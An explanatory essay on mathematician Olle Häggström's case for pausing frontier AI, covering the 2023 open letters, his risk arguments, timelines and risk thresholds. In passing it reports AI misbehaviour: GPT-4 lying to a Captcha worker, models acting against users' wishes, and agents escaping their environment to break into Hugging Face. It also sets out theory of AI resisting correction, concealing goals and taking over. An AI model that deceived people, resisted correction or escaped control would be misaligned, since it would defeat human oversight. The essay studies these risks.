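# Olle Häggström's support for pausing or slowing frontier AI development

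## Häggström and the open letters of 2023

Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, and a member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Since spring 2023 he has publicly argued that companies should halt, or at least slow, the development of the most powerful AI systems, because he thinks such systems could escape human control and even wipe out humanity.

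Häggström came to the subject in mid-career. According to his staff profile at Chalmers University of Technology, most of his research is in probability theory. He writes that "proving obscure theorems" had been fun but no longer motivated him, and that he wanted to work on the most crucial issues facing humanity. An early result was *Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity* (2016), which covers AI as one of many technologies that might transform society. In 2021 he published *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), a Swedish book on AI alone. He has blogged in Swedish and English since 2011. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, the first post on a newer blog, he calls the AI chapter of the 2016 book "very much out of date". The main change was that his estimate of the time left had shrunk from decades to years.

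Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build. In March 2023 the frontier was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as a person across all mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in the abilities that matter for gaining and keeping power. AI alignment is the problem of making sure that powerful AI has goals in line with human values and welfare.

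In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) explains why alignment is likely to be hard by distinguishing final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are steps towards something else. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a highly intelligent system could aim only to make paperclips (the standard example in this literature). Whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, acquires resources and keeps anyone from altering the goal. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and to conceal that goal while humans were still able to correct it.

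The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that killing people for the sake of paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they conflate facts with values, since a system may know what humans consider wrong without sharing the judgement. The reply seems sound as a defence of what is possible, but how likely companies' training methods are to produce such goals is a separate question. Häggström also concedes that his argument does not have the standing of a mathematical theorem.

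### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

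The demand was narrower than much of the later debate suggests. Training is the long computation in which a model is formed from data, so a ban on training bigger models would have left GPT-4 itself on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirms that the institute was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of systems already on the market.

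The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They argued that developers should build powerful AI only once there is well-justified confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. They quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." They named four precedents for restraint: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics.

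The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures on the letter. It named Häggström among the most prominent signatories, along with Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Within days, Häggström explained his position in *The expert's alarm*, an interview in the Swedish press (Kerpner, 2023). He said that the leading companies were under pressure to release products before they were safe, because each wanted to dominate the market first. Society could perhaps live with that risk for the moment, but it would grow as the systems became more powerful, and the biggest risk was "that we create an AI that destroys us". He also said that AI might solve the major problems of climate and natural resources if everything went right. Asked what would remove the danger, he answered that AI researchers could not really say, because even the developers do not understand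 what goes on inside their neural networks. If so, six months was a very short time to write protocols that would prove a system safe.

Häggström cited a test described in an OpenAI technical report as a sign of danger. GPT-4 had to get past a Captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It offered a human payment to solve the puzzle, and when the human asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be visually impaired. One episode in a test is weak evidence for a forecast of extinction, and in the 2024 essay Häggström calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless. He worried about a threshold beyond which a more capable model would deceive people systematically, for purposes that nobody could determine by examining its inner workings.

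Häggström said in an interview for *AI* in GU Journal, the University of Gothenburg's magazine, that he had not hesitated to sign the open letter, "but of course a pause is not enough". He already sided with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American theorist of AI risk who wanted an indefinite international ban and had refused to sign because he thought the letter underestimated the danger.

### The extinction statement

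Two months later Häggström signed the Center for AI Safety's single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not ask anyone to stop, slow down or submit to inspection.

The signatories reflect that difference. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, prominently lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, chief executives whose companies were building frontier models and continued to do so. None of the three is among the pause letter's prominent signatories. Yudkowsky, who had considered the March letter too weak, also signed the statement. The center wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took the gravest risks seriously, and people with such different views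 could all sign because the statement did not require them to do anything.

Häggström is on the official list of signatories, under "other notable figures" rather than "AI scientists". His signature is weak evidence of what he wants done, given who else signed. The March letter and his comments to journalists about it are far better evidence.

### The charge that the letter failed

No company paused. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the institute that published the letter, acknowledged on its first anniversary that the companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*). Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected them to stop work on models beyond GPT-4.

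Häggström does not consider the open letter calling for a six-month pause a failure. In *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, an article in AIM, an Indian magazine about AI, he argued that the signatories had got the public to discuss the safety and risks of AI. He said that a six-month pause had been neither realistic nor sufficient, and that the signatories proposed it "for concreteness", to get a discussion going.

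This is mostly not an excuse made up afterwards, because he told GU Journal at the end of March 2023, before anyone could know the outcome, that a pause was not enough and that the aim was to draw attention. But he also named a second aim at the time, to convince the right people to stop developing the systems so that legislation could catch up, and the letter failed to achieve it.

How much attention the letter won is harder to determine. Aguirre points to a busy year of regulation, in which President Biden issued an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries promised at a British summit to cooperate on safe AI, and the European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act. The letter deserves little credit for the vote on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed before the letter existed. Even without the letter, the release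 of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have pushed AI up the political agenda. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who also signed the letter, made the more modest claim to AIM that it had become acceptable for politicians to discuss harms from AI at all.

Attention did not hold steady, either. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026), podcast makers recalled the 30,000 signatures and concluded that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". By June, three years after the letter, progress in AI and Anthropic's report on AI systems that build their successors had brought the subject back into headlines around the world. In his July 2026 essay *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, Häggström complains that journalists wrongly reported in many of those headlines that Anthropic was calling for a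 pause, when the company had only said that the world should have the option of one.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, concluded from the episode that good intentions could not overcome the pressure to race. He told AIM that a company which paused alone would lose the lead to less scrupulous competitors. Some outside authority would have to tell all of them to stop at once. The signatories had foreseen this problem in their sentence about governments, but they had not said which governments should act or how.

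### Extinction and present harms

A different complaint came from people who share Häggström's distrust of the AI companies. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, critics accused the Future of Life Institute of putting imagined apocalypse before more immediate concerns. Adam Wickberg, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, went further in a Swedish newspaper debate that June. In *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt*, Wickberg (2023) argued that only the technology companies gain when people picture superintelligence as a menace. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, accepts that long-term risks matter but objects that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing.

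The complaint stems from a division between two research communities. AI ethics researchers study harms from present systems, such as deepfakes, energy use, loss of privacy, and biased decisions about loans and jobs. AI safety researchers study what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, so they concentrate on existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of control over the future. Häggström says he has tried to work in both fields but that his heart is in safety.

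His 2024 essay is largely a reply to the charge that AI safety distracts from AI ethics, which he treats as an empirical claim. If the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and money, whatever safety gains, ethics must lose. But alarm about safety may also draw people to the combined field, and if enough of that growth reaches ethics, it ends up with more than it had. Häggström cites two preliminary studies that support the second possibility. Erich Grunewald examined various measures of attention and funding for AI ethics after the letters of spring 2023 and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year. Daniel Friedrich ran an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics.

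Häggström rightly calls neither study conclusive. ChatGPT became widely known during the months that Grunewald examined, which would have raised interest in both fields. Friedrich's experiment avoids that problem, but people can state support for a cause without giving anything up, while legislators' time and research budgets are limited. Still, the evidence and the pause letter itself both count against critics' confidence that talk of safety takes attention and resources away from ethics. The letter's signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs before they asked about loss of control, and most of the regulation they wanted would also apply to present harms.

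Häggström answers the suspicion that warnings are marketing by saying that nobody needs to settle the companies' motives, since many independent researchers, including some Nobel laureates, have reached the same assessment. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk because Anthropic or OpenAI talks about it, but it doesn't refute Wickberg's point about profit, because a warning can be both true and good for business. Häggström himself observed in 2024 that the heads of the leading companies gave "at least lip service" to safety by signing the extinction statement, but continued to race.

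The dispute over attention depends on whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom Häggström quotes, calls it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and if she is right, money spent on it is wasted. Moa Johansson, an AI researcher at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg, made a more sober case to GU Journal in 2023. She said that ChatGPT was nowhere near general intelligence, that a bigger neural network would not necessarily become superintelligent, and that the things to watch were fraud, disinformation and political manipulation. She agreed with Häggström that legislation was necessary. Her description of ChatGPT fitted that spring's system better than it fits later ones. In April 2026, as Häggström points out, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at cyberattack. Johansson's point about network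 size is a reason to avoid certainty, but one can accept it and still think the risk is too large to take.

Häggström finds the counterarguments of AI ethicists so weak that he looks for psychological reasons why they keep making them. He suggests that they may have mocked science fiction so often that they have come to believe their own jokes, or that people who see society as a conflict between the privileged and the marginalised may have trouble with a danger that affects everyone alike. He also blames his own side for talking too much about the far future when it could have said that people alive now might die. He labels all this speculative. It is also hard to reconcile with his later defence of Anthropic's warnings, where he rightly insists that one can judge a claim without knowing the speaker's motives.

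He ended the 2024 essay by calling on the AI ethics and AI safety communities to unite against the accelerationists, who think that caution and regulation are the real threat to a prosperous future with AI. By July 2026 he had grown doubtful. He now writes that the ethics camp fears AI because it is too stupid and the safety camp because it is becoming too smart, and that people who disagree about that may not be able to cooperate. In 2024 he had reported that the demands for silence came overwhelmingly from ethicists, and that safety researchers almost never asked ethicists to step back. In 2026 he writes that the ethics camp bears "a grave responsibility" because, by belittling what AI can do, it keeps the public from understanding the danger and unintentionally helps the billionaires who drive the race. He now thinks, as those ethicists did, that the other camp's way of talking about AI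 does harm, though he is not asking anyone to give up work on bias or privacy.

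## Why he thinks dangerous AI may be close

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström bases his view of the danger on three claims. Claim 1a is that people can build a machine that far surpasses humans in the mental abilities that matter for taking over the world. Claim 1b is that they can do so fairly soon. Claim 2 is that unless they align the machine's goals closely with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

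If the claims hold, anyone who keeps building more capable AI without solving alignment risks creating a superintelligence in conflict with humanity. This outcome is a risk rather than a certainty, because claim 2 contains the word "may" and the danger arises only if developers carry on while alignment remains unsolved. The argument also doesn't require certainty about the claims. If someone gives even odds that such a machine is possible, even odds that it would then come soon, and even odds that it would then turn on humanity, the chance of catastrophe is one in eight. Häggström puts the present risk of extinction "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", though he also writes that nobody has reliable estimates.

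Häggström rejects the objection that a program which only produces text can do no harm until robotics catches up. He argues that AI agents already act on the internet, and that an AI without robots could manipulate or employ people. A small example is GPT-4's offer to pay a human to solve a Captcha. His argument refutes the idea that text is harmless, but it does not show that an AI could recruit enough people, for long enough, to take control of a society.

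### Whether such a machine is possible

Häggström derives claim 1a from two assumptions. One is that evolution, an imperfect process, left humans far below the highest attainable intelligence. The other is that thinking is information processing, which silicon can do as well as brain tissue can.

In a lecture in Lund in May 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"), Häggström (2025) answered two common objections from sceptics, that a language model only predicts the next word of a text and that its neural network only multiplies matrices (tables of numbers). By the same reasoning, he said, Einstein's brain could not have been intelligent, because it consisted of atoms, all of them utterly stupid. He uses the term "reductio ad reductem" for the mistake of concluding that a whole does not exist because it breaks down into simple parts.

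The Einstein example refutes the principle that simple parts cannot form an intelligent whole. It does not show that any particular language model is intelligent, since a stone also consists of atoms and is not intelligent. It also does not address Moa Johansson's point that a bigger neural network will not necessarily become superintelligent. Someone who believes that Einstein's mind was more than his brain could reject the example, but would then need an argument against the assumption that thinking is information processing.

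A more common objection is that language models make silly mistakes that no intelligent being would make. Häggström responded by asking everyone in the room who had never said anything stupid to raise a hand. The joke counters the idea that one blunder disproves intelligence, but it is a weaker answer to people who think the models' errors are too frequent or too strange for anyone to rely on them.

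His more useful answer is that AI does not have to be good at everything to take over. He told the Lund audience that people, himself included, had overused the concept of AGI, which makes it easy to dismiss AI whenever it fails at one simple task. In his view, a takeover depends on whether AI becomes sufficiently better than humans at a sufficiently broad range of relevant skills. He suggested language, because people exercise so much power by speaking and writing, and perhaps above all software development. He did not think an AI would need to be able to tie a shoelace. This makes claim 1a easier to believe but harder to test, because there is no agreed list of the skills a takeover would require.

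### Whether it would be hostile

Häggström supports claim 2 with theory and observation. The theory is the argument about final and instrumental goals from his 2024 essay. The observations are that existing models have seriously misbehaved in laboratory tests and everyday use, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

Many people find it more natural to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent AI would also be moral. Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, an essay for the Swedish magazine Opulens, answers by defining intelligence as the capacity to predict and plan flexibly and efficiently so as to achieve given goals, whatever they are. That definition supports the reply he gave to Müller and Cannon: an AI can know human values, as language models in some respects already do, without endorsing them. (A swindler, after all, has to understand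 honesty rather well.)

The definition alone would not persuade a philosopher who thinks a fully rational being must be moved by moral truths, so Häggström adds a comparison with humans. They are the most intelligent species on the planet, yet they destroy ecosystems and run what he calls a barbaric meat industry. He sees no reason to expect an unaligned superintelligence to show people more concern than they show pigs and chickens.

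The comparison is good evidence that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but poor evidence of how likely hostility is. Evolution never selected humans for being useful to chickens, whereas companies train their models to be useful to people. Claim 2 therefore depends heavily on how well that training works. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) quotes at length a statement by Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who thinks it works poorly. Shlegeris writes that in many cases over the previous six months AI systems "took crazy actions that they knew were against the wishes" of users and developers. Such cases fit Häggström's distinction between knowing and endorsing. They show that the training is unreliable, but not that a more capable system would try to seize power.

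### From decades to months

Häggström concedes that claim 1b is "much more open to reasonable debate" than claim 1a. In 2016 he believed the great AI transition was most likely at least decades away. He recalls that his timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach a given level, gradually shrank from about 2019. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and finally saw the need to take timelines of years seriously.

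In the Lund lecture, Häggström cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of how long a task a model could complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The length had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in spring 2025, doubling every seven months on average. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about 35 hours, most of a working week. Häggström acknowledged that fitting a curve in this way involves large uncertainties, but thought that progress since 2024 had been even faster.

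He also relied on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes as good as the best humans at developing AI sometime in 2027. The leading companies put hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work, and within a few months they have superintelligence. The scenario has two endings, one in which humanity is extinct by 2030 and another in which it fares considerably better.

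The mechanism in the scenario is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, so progress speeds up. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, but Häggström admits that it long remained very idealised and that researchers have only recently tied it to data. The most striking data so far came on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

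A small METR team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

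Six days later Häggström wrote that recursive self-improvement seemed much nearer than people had believed, and called for the emergency brakes. On 17 November, in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he repeated that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years", but added that nothing is certain. By then he had listened to an interview with Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. According to Häggström, Christiano considered it plausible that AI systems would escape control and overthrow the US government within 6 to 12 months, but stressed that timelines are highly uncertain.

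### The sum that comes to twelve months

The most precise argument for "months" that Häggström quotes comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra starts from the observation that about a year's worth of progress took AI from modestly speeding up research to nearly doubling its pace. Suppose that the same amount of progress always doubles the pace again. At the present, doubled pace it takes six months, after which progress runs at four times the original rate. The next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks. In months, the doublings add up as follows:

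6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12

After n doublings, 12 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months have passed. This total approaches 12 but never reaches it, so infinitely many doublings would fit within the year. The first four take 11.25 months, after which progress runs at 32 times the original rate.

Cotra calls the extrapolation to infinite capabilities naive. She expects progress to meet a ceiling on how efficient software can become, though she thinks that ceiling is very far above today's systems. The extrapolation could also fail well before progress reaches the ceiling. The total is 12 months only if each doubling requires no more progress than the one before. If each required one and a half times as much, the total would be 24 months. If each required twice as much, every doubling would take six months and the total would grow without limit.

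Cotra explains through modelling why later doublings might be harder. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. AI researchers speed up progress only in the algorithms, so to double overall progress they have to improve the algorithms two or three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and a company's supply of chips is fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so the company needs nine times the labour to triple its output. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that AI must already be multiplying the researchers' labour by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

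Another doubling would therefore need another large multiple of labour. AI might supply it, since a company can run many copies of a model, but those copies would compete for the chips needed to test their ideas. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about computing power as a bottleneck, because progress sped up anyway (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson, 2026). But a shortage could still slow progress later, and some algorithms may emerge only at larger scales of training. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research considerably sooner than he did. He still calls an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, "far from inevitable".

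The starting figure is also less certain than the calculation makes it look. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. At 1.4, the first doubling has not happened yet. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic, to avoid helping rival developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the present acceleration, which is a premise of Cotra's extrapolation. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

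However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, and Cotra thinks it already has.

The alarmed experts Häggström presents are less independent of one another than they may appear. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, citing METR's assessment as the main recent evidence and referring readers to Cotra for the modelling. Kokotajlo commented on Cotra's draft, and his own group used METR's estimate to calculate that the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They now forecast that, unless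 someone deliberately slows development, during 2027 a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. An error in METR's estimate would shift all these forecasts in the same direction.

METR's finding is a good reason to shorten timelines, but it is weak evidence for any particular date. Even Shlegeris thinks superintelligence is more likely than not to take longer than a year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Häggström's "months" is best read as a possibility he refuses to rule out. His argument does not depend on a timeline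 that short, since claim 1b refers only to the not-too-distant future.

### The Svenska Dagbladet survey

On 11 November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published about 50 researchers' estimates of P(doom), which the reporter, Henning Eklund, defined as the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Häggström (2026) writes in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* that the answers varied widely. The three highest all came from mathematicians at Chalmers: Torbjörn Lundh, Johan Wästlund and Häggström himself.

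Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University answered zero. Häggström quotes the newspaper's account of Papapetrou's reason, which was that nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can intentionally circumvent safety measures, hide their intentions or act in ways that humans cannot control. Häggström allows that Eklund may have misreported this reasoning, but calls it a double error. He finds the factual claim bizarre after that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because he regards the attack as a clear demonstration of such abilities. He also argues that the claim would not justify an answer of zero even if it were true, just as a football team can have some chance of beating a stronger opponent next Monday even if nobody has clearly shown that it can.

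The football comparison shows that zero is the wrong answer, particularly because the question covered the years up to 2050 and not only today's systems, but it is no argument against an answer of 1%. The dispute about the facts is harder to settle, because people can agree on what a system did and still disagree about whether it acted intentionally.

Eklund asked the three mathematicians why their figures were so high. Häggström answered that mathematicians were not generally more clear-sighted than others, but that computer scientists might be worse at this question. Funding for AI research had collapsed twice, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, after researchers promised too much. He suggests that these "AI winters" created a taboo against speculating about future AI that remains strongest in computer science departments. Researchers who refuse to discuss anything beyond today's systems can easily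 start to assume that progress is about to stop, which makes the risk look negligible.

He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that he cannot be certain. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the views of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whom he cites as leading AI researchers who warn of catastrophe. And it explains why people might hold a mistaken view without showing that the view is mistaken. His psychological explanations of the AI ethicists have the same weakness.

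Wästlund gave a different answer, though he conceded that the three colleagues might have influenced one another. As a schoolboy in the 1980s, he wrote a short program that played five-in-a-row. The program scored each empty square by how well a move there would help its own line or block the opponent's, then played the square with the highest score. It never looked a move ahead, but to his classmates it seemed to plan and to want to win. Wästlund concluded that people underestimate what simple calculations can produce until they have seen it happen. Häggström made a similar point in his reply about Einstein's brain.

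Mathematical training does not lead everyone to a high estimate of the risk. Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician, also thinks that such training makes people well suited to studying the problem, and he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined because he did not know how worried he should be.

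## Why he calls the AI companies' race reckless

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström begins with a taxi ride. A passenger is in the back seat with two close family members when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release the new model GPT-5.

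Häggström notes three differences between the driver and Altman, each of which he thinks gives Altman more reason for restraint. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new AI model. The stakes are also vastly greater with AI, where eight billion lives are at risk for the sake of a product useful to many millions of people. Finally, the driver at least asked for permission, which Altman has not done.

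The size of the stakes supports his case less clearly than the other two do. Saving five minutes might be worth a 1% risk if the taxi were taking a dying child to hospital, and people who expect AI to cure diseases see its development that way. But their argument only works if the delay itself is harmful, because the taxi can also cross once the bridge comes down. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, told the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she would expect the world in general to reject a "whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation in exchange for getting AI's benefits sooner.

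Häggström finds one precedent for gambling with everything on the planet. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test, known as Trinity, in July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating and gathering resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". It still released GPT-4 in March 2023 (Häggström mistakenly gives April).

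The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. But the people in charge did not know that then, so the good outcome does not show that they chose well. Nor does the lack of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 show that releasing them was a good decision. The precedent is slightly weaker than Häggström presents it, because the physicists' report is dated 1946, the year after the test. But the physicists could calculate how a known gas behaves at a given temperature, whereas no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do, and this difference strengthens his case.

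### How much risk is acceptable

Nobody can insist on zero risk, because, as Häggström points out, even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. He would not be concerned if GPT-5 had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of ending civilisation, so the limit on acceptable risk must be somewhere above that.

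He tries one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is the population multiplied by the probability:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Even so, he won't call such a risk forbidden based on the calculation alone. His worry goes back to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice involved in believing in God. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake can justify almost anything, and decision theorists still disagree about when such calculations are valid.

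Counting future generations makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, which raises the expected toll of a one-in-a-million risk from 8,000 to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies or as software, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can yield trillions of expected deaths. Avoiding every such risk would rule out even crossing a street. Häggström sees much merit in longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today, but he now considers it "an impractical detour" here. If AI may kill everyone now alive by 2030, he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now.

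His caution matters mainly to readers who think the risk is minute. At a probability of 10%, the expected death toll is 800 million people now living, and the calculation no longer depends on a tiny probability.

In February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

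Häggström presents this as a bold declaration and attributes it to Aaronson's hope that AI will save humanity from other dangers. In the original post, however, Aaronson's central reason was "curiosity and wonder". He wanted to see a machine prove theorems that people could not, and perhaps explain consciousness or what came before the Big Bang. He also wanted to find out whether AI could help with climate change and war, but said he did not know.

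The 2% was a limit, but many readers took it for a forecast. Two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson corrected them and gave a forecast, also about 2%, for the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". This is a better argument for developing AI than curiosity, because on these figures AI does not raise the total risk of extinction. It fails on Häggström's figures, since AI would have to remove more than ten percentage points of other risk to avoid raising the total. Aaronson has since shifted his view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, he wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had and that "the least I can do is update".

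Häggström gives no exact figure for his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is way above 10⁻³⁰ and way below his double-digit estimate of the present risk. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks such figures as a way to "just make up a number" when a question is too complicated to think through. Häggström is open to that complaint because he writes in his own paper that no reliable estimates exist. But he puts the burden of proof on the developers, who he says should convincingly demonstrate that the risk is small before they deploy a model. He can therefore call them reckless without a precise figure if they have not done so.

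In his 2023 post, Aaronson argued against setting the burden of proof that way. He wrote that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, certain they were saving the world, kept demanding more safety until the plants became too expensive, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and contributed to the climate crisis. The example shows that refusing a technology can also do great harm, but people can recover from a reactor accident and change their policy, which they could not do after extinction. Aaronson also argued that ChatGPT had caused no deaths and that the "alien" had not yet drawn a weapon. That was a fair description of early 2023, but it fits less well after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face.

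### One release or many

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He concludes that "after a few dozen releases our species will more likely be extinct than alive".

The arithmetic is right if the risks are independent. When each release has a probability p of causing catastrophe, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per release, the chance of survival falls below half at the 35th:

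0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 2% reflects a single unknown, such as whether the companies' shared training methods will produce hostile systems above a certain level of ability. Then either the first model above that level is fatal or none is, so 35 releases carry about the same total risk as one, near 2%. The actual risk is probably between the two estimates, because the companies use similar methods but each can make its own mistakes.

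His practical advice, that a limit on risk has to cover the whole enterprise, holds either way. To keep the total below 2% over 35 independent releases, each one would have to carry a risk of less than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Aaronson defines his 2% as the total risk he would accept in exchange for everything AI might ever reveal, so no company can apply it anew to each product.

The same distinction weakens the comparison with the taxi. Häggström's double-digit estimate concerns continued AI development, whereas Altman was deciding whether to release one model. Häggström never estimates the risk of that release, which may have been far below 1%. His charge of recklessness is therefore more convincing against the companies' continued development of AI than against any particular release.

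### Consent

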